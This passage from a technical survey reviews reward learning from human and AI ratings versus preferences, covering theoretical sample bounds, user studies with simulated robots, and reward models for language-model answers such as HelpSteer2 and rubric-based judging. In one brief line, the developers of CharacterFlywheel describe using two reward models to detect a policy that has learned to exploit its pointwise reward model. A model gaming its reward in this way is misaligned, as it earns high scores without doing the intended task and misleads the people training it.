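on some version of the problem. Getting below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ runs, or 262,144 for $H = 20$. Until the recorded agent happens to produce the one correct sequence, every label is 0. Feedback at each step would reveal the whole sequence after a single run, because a wrong action at any step means that the other one was right.

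To measure how much the labels hide, Ren and Xie compare pairs of candidate reward functions $r$ and $r'$, writing $R(\tau; r)$ for the label that $r$ implies:

$$\kappa = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[(r_h - r_h')^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R(\tau; r) - R(\tau; r'))^2\big]}.$$

In the all-or-nothing chain, two candidates can disagree about every step and still imply the same label for all but two of the $2^H$ possible runs. This makes $\kappa$ at least $H2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for $H = 20$. Another example is a game that ends at the first failure. Two good steps worth 1 each followed by a failure worth −1 give the same score, 1, as ten steps worth 0.1 each. A polynomial number of runs is enough if $\kappa$ and a similar coefficient for planning are moderate and the label combines the rewards in a suitably regular way.

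The exponential growth in the number of trajectories needed also depends on the recorded agent being bad at the task. An agent that chose correctly 95% of the time would complete all 20 steps in 36% of its runs, and the correct sequence would be easy to spot. All-or-nothing ratings therefore require the most trajectories early in training, when almost every run fails.

### Coverage of steps or of whole runs

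Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from whole-run totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Ren and Xie's extra factor of $H$ is polynomial, so the two results are consistent.

Jia and colleagues fit a reward model to exact totals by least squares. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward is in a finite class $\mathcal R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted return of every policy $\pi$ is at most of order

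$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{K}},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the coverage coefficient for $\pi$. On the same scale, Ren and Xie's regret bound is $H\sqrt{C/K}$, which is tighter by $\sqrt H$ even though it allows noisy labels.

The data only need to cover individual steps, not every whole run that the new policy could produce. This is surprising because the model is fitted to whole runs. In the 20-step chain, the recorded agent takes the best action half the time at each step, so the coverage coefficient is only 2, even though the agent produces the best complete run about once in a million attempts.

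In an MDP, model errors that cancel in the recorded runs should also cancel in a new policy's runs. Suppose that all runs pass through a gate halfway, and that the model overrates the first half by some amount and underrates the second half by the same amount. If a new policy could combine an overrated first half with a second half that the model rates correctly, the recorded runs would include such combinations too, because what happens after the gate doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The error would then show up in their totals. The errors can cancel in all the recorded combinations only if the model overrates every first half by about the same amount, and in that case they also cancel in the new policy's runs.

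This argument works only if many different runs pass through the same states. If the state contains the full history, as it does when a language model writes one token at a time, only one path leads to each state. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of steps is then equivalent to coverage of whole runs. Adding the history to the state is also the general remedy for non-Markovian ratings, but it can therefore require exponentially more data.

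*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own runs. It uses coverability instead of coverage. Coverability is the smallest coverage coefficient that any single dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration. With coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ and models of complexity $d$, the paper's algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\, d H^3/\varepsilon^2$ runs, again for returns between 0 and 1. This is within a factor of about $H$ of the number that a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

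The algorithm chooses its reward and value functions together, and chooses both optimistically. When a method instead fits the reward first and explores afterwards, the fitted reward may be too low in a region the agent hasn't explored. The agent may then avoid that region and never collect the ratings that would correct the error. Chen and colleagues show that in the worst case, no number of runs is enough for a method that fits the reward first. Most practical methods for learning from ratings work this way, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

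Chen and colleagues also construct problems with $d$-dimensional rewards in which each run has only two steps. An agent that sees the reward for each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in $d$.

Adding two rewards can hide much of the information they give separately. Suppose the agent chooses a direction $a$ in $d$ dimensions, and let $x = w \cdot a - 0.5$ for an unknown direction $w$. The first step earns $x$ and the second earns $\max(0, -x)$, so the total is $\max(0, x)$. An agent that sees the first reward can work out $w$ after about $d$ choices. But the total is zero unless $a$ already points roughly towards $w$, and in 100 dimensions only about one random direction in 20 million does.

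This doesn't contradict the positive result, because coverability is very large when the agent has so many actions to choose from. With step rewards, the simple form of the reward function makes up for the large coverability, but the total reward doesn't have that form.

### How far real ratings fit the theory

The bounds show how the number of runs grows, but they are a poor guide to the number itself. For 50-step segments, $C = 2$ and a regret of 5 out of 50, $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ equals 500,000, before constants and logarithms. White and colleagues' simulated robots learned to walk from 1,000 or 2,000 ratings of segments that long. Their simulated teacher made no random errors, and a reward model that generalises between similar states has much less to learn than in the worst case. Ren and Xie's lower bound doesn't conflict with this result because, with its proven constant, it applies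 only from 160,000 runs upwards, where it guarantees a regret of at least 0.006 out of 50.

The growth rates are still a reason to collect ratings of short segments when the teacher gives only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and of whole runs when the teacher can give a reliable numerical total. Human ratings probably lie between a sum and an all-or-nothing verdict. For example, a teacher may add up small faults in a robot's walk but fail any run in which the robot falls over.

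Coverage is easier to achieve when the teacher rates the agent's current behaviour during training. But the fixed-dataset theorems assume independent runs from one policy, and all these guarantees assume the teacher's standards don't change.

Rating classes violate a more basic assumption. The theorems for scores assume that a label equals the return on average, and those for thumbs and preferences assume that errors follow a known formula. Neither assumption holds when a teacher sorts runs into "bad", "neutral" and "good" with unknown cut-offs. As in the garden example, even consistent ratings of every possible route may not determine the robot's best choice, and in that case no number of ratings is enough.

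## How people rate, and how well their ratings teach

Human teachers may not behave as the guarantees in the last section assume. White et al. and Kharyal et al. each tested their method on people, 28 in total.

### Half an hour of ratings, half an hour of preferences

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do a backflip. Each person taught their robot twice, once by rating single clips "good" or "bad" and once by choosing the better of two clips. The order was random, each session lasted 30 minutes, and the clips were one or two seconds long. The agent learned during the session and then continued training alone, up to 4 million steps.

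Participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute, which is about 420 ratings or 260 preferences in half an hour. In Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. But each preference covers two clips, so people got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. A rating with only two classes carries at most one bit of information, the same as a preference. White and colleagues' complaint about preferences therefore applies to the ratings in their own study, and the advantage of ratings here was that people gave more of them.

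Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on preferences in Cheetah, and at least as well in Swimmer. One participant's ratings in Cheetah led to a final return below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the task. They also report results for the best three participants in each task, where ratings did better than preferences. Choosing the best three afterwards leaves out the failures, which a prospective user would want to know about. One failure among seven people is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to above 50%.

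The backflip is the most realistic of the three tasks because it had no ready-made reward function. White and colleagues watched the best policy from each method and found that both could do a backflip, but that the one learned from ratings looked more like what they had in mind. This is weak evidence, because they developed the rating method themselves.

In the questionnaires, participants described giving preferences as more demanding and more discouraging than giving ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparing clips because it was more challenging. These answers all concern ratings of "good" or "bad", the simplest possible scale.

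### From two classes to twelve

In a separate test, one of the paper's authors rated Cheetah clips using every number of classes from two to eight, with three training runs for each. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues argue that eight is too many for a rater to give each class a clear meaning. The test had only this one rater, who knew what the study was about, but if the result holds for other people, the two-class user study underestimates what ratings can do.

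Kharyal and colleagues let their eight participants choose the number of classes. Seven people rated Reacher, the robot-arm task, and six rated Hopper, this time hopping forward. They could replay a clip, skip it if they were unsure, or add a lower rating if a clip was worse than any before it. They saw 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and the researchers randomly selected 100 of each person's ratings per task for training.

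Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging just over six. They filled the classes very unevenly, and some put only one clip in a class. Kharyal and colleagues think people gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns because they care about things the environment reward leaves out. But inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Showing people some clips twice would help distinguish the two explanations.

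The instructions probably made the ratings more alike. The Hopper instructions ranked falling over at once as worst, then standing briefly, then hopping once, with hopping several times as best. The Reacher instructions ranked slow, controlled movements above fast ones. The study therefore partly tests how well people apply a standard they were given.

The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings with R4, and five with White and colleagues' loss:

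| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, White and colleagues' loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

Agents trained with R4 also learned faster in both tasks. Both losses used the same ratings, so differences between raters can't explain the gap. The Hopper test is consistent with six values per method, one for each rater. The Reacher test is consistent with only five, although seven people rated that task. Those five values may be training seeds, in which case the p-value doesn't measure how much results vary between raters.

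Samples of this size can reveal a large difference between two algorithms, especially when both learn from the same ratings, but not how often rating goes wrong. If none of eight people had a particular problem, as many as 31% of people might still have it. Six of the eight also worked in AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning.

Participants gave their workload an average score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The first three didn't fill in the survey, because the researchers added it partway through the study. The average includes physical demand, which is bound to be low for someone watching clips. Mental demand scored 2.29, and participants rated their own success at 4.86 out of 7, so they found the work easy but were only moderately confident that they had done it well. The study had no preference condition, so it can't show whether ratings are easier to give than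 preferences, or whether they teach an agent better.

### What goes wrong with human ratings

People use the same scale differently. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate German-to-English machine translations on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's α, was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same average and spread raised it to 0.28, so differences in how harshly people rate explain some, but not most, of the disagreement.

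Rescaling makes sense only if everyone has rated similar material, as these students had. Someone who rates only an agent's poor first attempts should have a low average, and rescaling would hide how bad the attempts were. Kharyal and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a separate reward model to each person, which requires enough ratings from each person.

One person's standards can also drift. Suppose the garden robot spends its early training in the flowerbeds, and the teacher, pleasantly surprised by PGGG, rates it good. A week later the robot mostly keeps to the path, and the teacher rates PPGG neutral. At any one time, the teacher would have preferred PPGG to PGGG. But PGGG has the higher rating in the dataset, so any step reward that fits the ratings must be higher for grass than for path. Asking the teacher to compare the two routes directly would have avoided this.

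Kreutzer and colleagues showed their raters 200 of the translations twice. On average, raters' agreement with their own earlier ratings was only 0.40, though this figure reflects random slips as well as drift. Kharyal and colleagues cite medical research in which patients changed their internal standards when rating their own fatigue or quality of life. R4's changing classes can handle a teacher who openly merges two classes or adds a new one, but they don't help if the teacher keeps the word "good" and quietly changes what it means.

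*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface designed to keep scores consistent. It shows each new trajectory next to four that the user has already scored, two with similar predicted returns and two with similar movements. The user can revise the old scores or skip the new trajectory. In a small test with real users, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. Showing earlier trajectories makes each rating partly a comparison, which presumably reduces the speed that makes ratings attractive.

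There is much less evidence about fatigue. White and colleagues list attention span and fatigue as open problems and leave measuring their effects to future work. Researchers do plan around both. In one test in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, a full set of pairwise comparisons would have taken 153 questions, and the researchers stopped the test after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. A simple way to measure fatigue's effect would be to repeat the same clips early and late in a session and compare how consistently people rate them.

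Even a perfectly consistent rater leaves clips in the same class tied, which limits what can be learned from the ratings. A hundred clips form 4,950 pairs. If the rater sorts them into two equal classes, 2,450 pairs are tied, and if 80 clips are bad and 20 good, 3,350 are. White and colleagues accept that their method may therefore learn a less refined reward than preferences would. More classes mean fewer ties, but only as long as people can tell the classes apart.

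### Ratings or preferences?

Pairwise preferences avoid the problems of harsh raters and drifting cut-offs, and they can rank two good clips, but they do not show whether either clip is good. Kreutzer and colleagues add that researchers can rescale five-point ratings to correct for how each rater uses the scale, but have no similar correction for a rater's habits in comparing pairs.

They compared the two formats by having 14 people judge the same translations in pairs:

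| Measure | Five-point ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves (α) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease (1 = very difficult, 10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Preferences did slightly better, but the difference in self-agreement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16). These raters found comparisons a little easier, whereas White and colleagues' participants found ratings easier. The number of classes or the material may explain this difference. Kreutzer and colleagues' raters had trouble weighing different kinds of errors against each other, which is rarely a problem when rating a two-second clip as good or bad.

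Kreutzer and colleagues also dropped the raters who were least consistent with their own earlier judgments. Agreement between the remaining raters was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these figures as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But they cover only the most consistent 8 of 16 raters in one group and 5 of 14 in the other, and agreement was about the same in both groups before this selection.

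*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's ratings in the PluriHarms dataset varied within a theme, and compared this with random answers. Most people were more consistent than chance, and the consistency scores formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of unreliable raters. Any cut-off for reliability would therefore exclude some people who are hardly different from those it keeps.

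The ratings also trained a better translation system than the preferences did. The quality score (BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation) rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with a reward model fitted to ratings, and to 27.8 with one fitted to preferences. Simulated feedback, which contained no human error, gave scores of 28.2 and 27.8. The gap was about as large without human error, so it probably comes from the information in each kind of label or from the fitting method, not from how reliably people gave the labels.

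More recent evidence favours preferences over ratings for ranking items. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts each rate 50 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compare 612 pairs of the same paintings on each quality. The researchers turned both kinds of judgement into rankings and measured how well the experts agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings, and agreement was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and type of painting.

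Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still had the advantage when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Some of that advantage may come from ties, since a five-point scale can't fully rank 50 paintings. The result may not carry over to robot behaviour, because a person can take in two paintings at a glance but has to watch two clips.

The ratings helped set the overall level of the scores. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. When they anchored the scores to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the two methods' scores differed by 0.16 points on average. Without these anchors, they differed by 0.28.

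People may also pay attention to different things when rating than when comparing. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a study of language-model answers, annotators who compared two answers explained how they differed, while those who rated them mostly explained what was good about each. The ratings and comparisons sometimes contradicted each other.

A compromise is to ask how much better one trajectory is than another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), participants answered this with a slider. They found simply choosing the better trajectory slightly easier, but the robot learned considerably more from the slider. White and colleagues suggest using ratings first and preferences later. This order makes sense because almost everything an agent does early on is bad, and a quick rating is enough to record that. Later, many clips fall into the top class, and only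 comparisons can separate them. But these clips also look the most alike, so comparing them will be slow and probably less consistent.

### Simulated teachers

Most of what researchers know about these algorithms comes from simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithm with people other than the authors, and only 41% of those had included non-experts, which is at most nine of the 45 studies. Research on ratings also tends to rely on simulated teachers. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, for example, tests its method only on synthetic ratings.

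Metz and colleagues simulated all six of their feedback types in ten environments, with 10,000 labels of each type. At least one other type matched or beat preferences across the environments. Descriptions usually gave the best policies, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings or preferences lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions did.

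These results depend heavily on how the program produces each label. The simulated descriptions were average true rewards for groups of similar states and actions, so they nearly gave the learner the reward function. A person would find it very hard to supply 10,000 of them. The simulated preferences left out pairs with nearly equal returns, which are the ones people find hardest. Some types of label also take longer to give than others. At the speeds in White and colleagues' study, 10,000 ratings would take 12 hours and 10,000 preferences would take 19 hours. Metz and colleagues call for human studies to find realistic noise levels for each type of label.

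Metz and colleagues also combined all six types by averaging the six reward models. In Half Cheetah, the combination matched the best single type, but in Walker it did no better than the average single type. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well agents trained on it performed. In the humanoid task, for example, demonstrations produced near-expert agents even though their reward model had a low correlation with the true reward.

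Where researchers have compared human and simulated teachers directly, the differences have often been small:

- In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, human labels for Atari games worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. In the game Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of it are confusing.
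- *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Simulated errors at that rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.
- In *MENTOR* (2024), human and simulated labels disagreed 10% to 20% of the time, but agents learned at similar speeds from both.
- Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between R4 trained on human ratings and R4 trained on simulated ones in Reacher.

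MENTOR concludes that simulated labels could replace human ones in its other experiments. This is reasonable when researchers tell people to judge by roughly the same goal as the benchmark. It doesn't follow for tasks like the backflip, where no one has written down the goal, and those are the tasks people need reward learning for.

Even tests with human raters can closely resemble the benchmark. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed its five volunteers each segment's true return to help them judge close pairs. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people who weren't authors each made 50 comparisons on two robot-arm tasks. They were given a description of the task and couldn't call a tie.

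Muslimani and Taylor tested their method on 16 people. The method first trains the reward model to give low rewards to random behaviour, so that people don't have to use labels to teach it this. With 40 or 48 preferences per run, it beat PEBBLE on either final return or learning speed in two simple balancing tasks. In one of them, it worked equally well with human and simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor chose these tasks because a few dozen preferences were enough to solve them, so the similarity between human and simulated teachers may not extend to harder ones. They also found no significant differences by age, gender or education, but 16 people are too few to rule such differences out.

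Simulated teachers could be more realistic. Researchers usually imitate human error by changing labels at random, as in Kharyal and colleagues' noise test. Such errors largely cancel, whereas a teacher whose standard for "good" keeps rising makes errors in one direction. A simulated teacher could have cut-offs that shift during training, its own number of rating classes, and a tendency to skip unclear clips. Kharyal and colleagues have released their participants' raw ratings, each on that person's own scale, which would be a starting point.

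## Ratings of language-model answers, and AI models as teachers

Developers of language models collect far more ratings than the robot studies did, and some now use AI models as raters.

### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In terms of Kharyal and colleagues' definition, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition function appends that token. The starting distribution $\rho$ covers the prompts that users send, and discounting is unnecessary because answers end. A complete answer is a trajectory. If the model is an agent that searches the web or runs code, the trajectory is the whole run, and the transitions also append whatever the tools return.

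The mapping strains at the reward. Instead of a number for each step, a typical reward model for text produces a single number $R(\tau)$ for the finished answer to a prompt, which amounts to

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} R(\tau) & \text{if } a \text{ ends the answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

El Asri and colleagues rejected this arrangement for dialogue systems because different trajectories can end in the same state. Here the final state contains the whole answer, so different trajectories end in different states, and any consistent set of ratings has a step reward that fits it. But the model recovers no useful reward for individual tokens, so if one false sentence earns an answer a low score, the reward doesn't show which sentence it was. Ratings of complete answers can't determine how to divide $R(\tau)$ among the tokens, because every division gives the same totals and therefore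 the same optimal policy.

### Regression on five-point ratings

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is an open dataset from NVIDIA. About 1,000 people rated 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. Agreement on helpfulness was moderate at first, with a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Clearer guidelines, reviews and the removal of unreliable raters raised it to 0.71, and a final round of filtering raised it to 0.79. The researchers discarded about half of all annotations and kept the three that agreed best for each answer, so agreement between two ordinary raters would be lower than 0.79.

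The reward model is a pretrained language model with an added linear layer. The layer converts the model's internal representation of the token that ends the answer into five numbers, one per attribute, and training minimises the squared error between these numbers and the ratings. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, a version based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8%. The same base model trained on two older preference datasets, Open Assistant and HH-RLHF, scored 79.1% and 73.9%. The original HelpSteer dataset also consisted of ratings but led to a score of only 66.1%, so these results don't show that ratings are better than preferences. That dataset had one rater per answer, so data quality probably mattered more than format.

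The method is regression on class numbers, which ranked flowerbeds above grass in the garden example. That error arose because the model had to divide each class number among steps that the routes shared. A text reward model scores each answer as a whole, so if it fits every rating, it orders the answers correctly whatever the spacing between classes. The spacing does matter when raters disagree and researchers average their ratings. Suppose one answer gets a 1 and a 4, and another gets two 3s. The second has the higher average, 3 to 2.5, but the first would have the higher average, 4.5 to 3, if the top class counted as 8 instead of 4.

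### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

After rating the two answers to a prompt, the HelpSteer2 annotators also compared them, choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in one direction or the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used these comparisons to test the two formats on the same material. For preferences they minimised the Bradley–Terry loss,

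$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\tau$ is the preferred answer. In one version they multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
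| Ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so sampling error alone is about half a point, and even the gain from combining the formats is not much larger. The formats were also not fully independent, because the same people gave both judgements, one straight after the other. The difference between two answers' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. Still, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons contained information that could not be recorded with five rating levels.

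RewardBench tests only the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure one advantage of ratings, which is that scores for different prompts can be compared. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves every preference unchanged. This is the text version of potential-based shaping. It doesn't change the optimal policy either, but it makes comparison across prompts impossible. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4 and mean the same thing from prompt to prompt, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best model that finished its training on preferences gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

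The researchers then used that reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Llama's score on Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, but only to 58.6 with PPO, a more elaborate one. The choice of optimiser therefore affected this score far more than the choice between ratings and preferences had affected the reward model's accuracy. REINFORCE also made Llama's answers to another set of test questions 27% longer.

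### Turning grades into numbers

A grade such as "slightly better" raises the same problem as a rating class, because a loss function needs a number for it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The label $Z$ is then 0.75, and the loss for a pair with reward difference $\Delta = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$ is

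$$-Z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss averaged over annotators is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the average label. The method therefore assumes that labels are right on average, which Liu, Pan and colleagues call the "wisdom of the crowd". Under that assumption, finer grades help because they are less noisy. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, a label of 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.16. Allowing ties, with a label of 0.5, can reduce the variance to 0.06 without changing the average.

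In their experiment, a large reward model simulated the annotators. A small Llama model trained on these labels scored 76.7% on RewardBench when the labels had two grades, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The simulated labels were right on average by construction, but people's labels may not be. If annotators say "slightly better" about pairs on which 95% of people would agree, the loss leads to a reward difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ instead of the correct $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$.

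The alternative is to learn the cut-offs between grades from the data, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* does. Its main method beat all three losses with hand-picked numbers in seven of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models. That is a respectable record, though less consistent than the paper suggests. The learned cut-offs also let the model predict grades. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting cut-offs to a finished reward model instead gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

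*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to the rating classes used for robots. A language model is given an answer, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 serve as a distribution over scores. Training on preferences raises the probability that the preferred answer scores higher. Labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" then place answers in the score ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Adding these labels slightly lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks for three of the four model sizes, but it cut the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. As with the paintings in Zhao and colleagues' study, the absolute labels mainly helped to set the level of the scores.

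### What developers report using

NVIDIA's next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), consists of 40,476 graded comparisons and has no ratings of single answers. More than 6,400 people, including specialists in science and programming, made the comparisons. A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), contains written feedback and edited answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, also describes two reward models trained on preferences. The pointwise model scores each answer separately, and its scores guide the reinforcement learning. The pairwise model picks the better of two answers. The developers use both for evaluation, which makes it easier to detect a policy that has learned to exploit the pointwise model. People compare answers in both companies' data, but the policy trains on a separate score for each answer.

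The HelpSteer3-Preference reward models show how much such a score can depend on style. A model trained on the English data scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was wordy. For a model trained on the multilingual data, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet training with the English reward model raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, the usual measure, from 62.4 to 87.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. Arena Hard's judge is a language model, so this result may partly reflect a bias toward long answers that the judge and the English reward model share.

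A reward model can also write a critique before giving its score. On JudgeBench, a test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones, models trained on all the HelpSteer3-Preference data scored 75.1% with critiques and 68.9% without. For models trained on only the English data, critiques made almost no difference (73.4% with and 73.7% without). Averaging 32 scores raised the 75.1% result to 78.6%. But scoring with a critique takes over 100 times as much computation, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues consider impractical for training a policy.

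### A vision-language model that rates robots

Luu and colleagues replaced the human teacher in robot tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that accepts images as well as text. The prompt contains a description of the task and one or more images of the robot's behaviour. Gemini analyses what happened, then chooses a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good". The researchers use these ratings to train a reward model with the modified loss described earlier, and the agent learns from that model while Gemini keeps rating new segments. A person supplies only the task description and the prompt wording.

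The method had the best results in six of seven simulated tasks or groups of tasks, with three runs each. Its closest competitor used preferences from the same model. The two did about equally well at opening a drawer, but the preference method almost completely failed at household tasks such as picking up an object or cooling it in a fridge. The budget for the 20 household tasks was 1,500 labels, or 75 per task. Luu and colleagues also point out that vision-language models tend to report a difference between two equally bad segments, whereas a rating can record that both are bad.

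In two groups of household tasks, agents trained on the ratings outperformed agents trained on the simulator's own sparse reward. A real robot arm trained with this method opened a drawer in 60% of trials, compared with 37% when trained on a success-or-failure reward and 23% when trained to imitate the human demonstrations.

These success rates are indirect evidence that the ratings were mostly right, but only for tasks whose outcome is visible in a picture. Rating with four classes gave worse policies than rating with two or three in both tasks tested, probably because the model applied the extra classes inconsistently. Success can also hide systematic errors in the ratings. For example, training on RoboReward-8B's ratings made Luo and colleagues' robot open both the correct and the wrong drawer more often.

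### Scoring answers against a rubric

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but no program can check medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the judgement into a checklist for each prompt. A strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy, a language model with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 answers to the prompt. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer using the checklist, so there is no separate reward model to fit. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

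One way to compute the score is to have the judge mark each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$) and take the weighted share,

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(\tau)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

This is a sum over criteria instead of steps, with weights set by hand at 1 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. It has some of the same difficulties as an engineered reward. Suppose the rubric for a question about a baby's fever has one criterion of each type, and the essential one is to tell the parents to seek urgent care. An answer that omits this warning but meets the other criteria still scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66.

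The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall, and that fixed weights could be brittle. They also tested how much the rubric contributes, by training on 3,500 medical prompts and evaluating on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians:

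| What the judge had when rating answers from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Compared with plain ratings, a reference answer and a rubric each add about eight points on HealthBench, and a rubric based on a reference answer adds twelve. Plain ratings train the model less well, although they are the simplest to set up. But HealthBench favours rubrics because it also scores by rubric, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids both problems, the advantage over plain ratings was smaller, at up to 7% in relative terms.

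Gunjal and colleagues tested the judges on about 3,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contained an answer that practitioners had approved and a version of it that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small judges improved the most. Planted errors are probably easier to list in a rubric than differences that two doctors might disagree about.

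Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks final answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which mixing the two rewards did better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

### Whether the AI teacher's standard is the right one

AI teachers can supply far more ratings than people can. One pass through Gunjal and colleagues' 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 answers each, takes 320,000 ratings, 15 times the number of answers in HelpSteer2. Rating 16 answers separately takes 16 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair would take 120. For $n$ answers, comparing every pair takes on the order of $n^2$ calls (*RewardAnything*, 2025).

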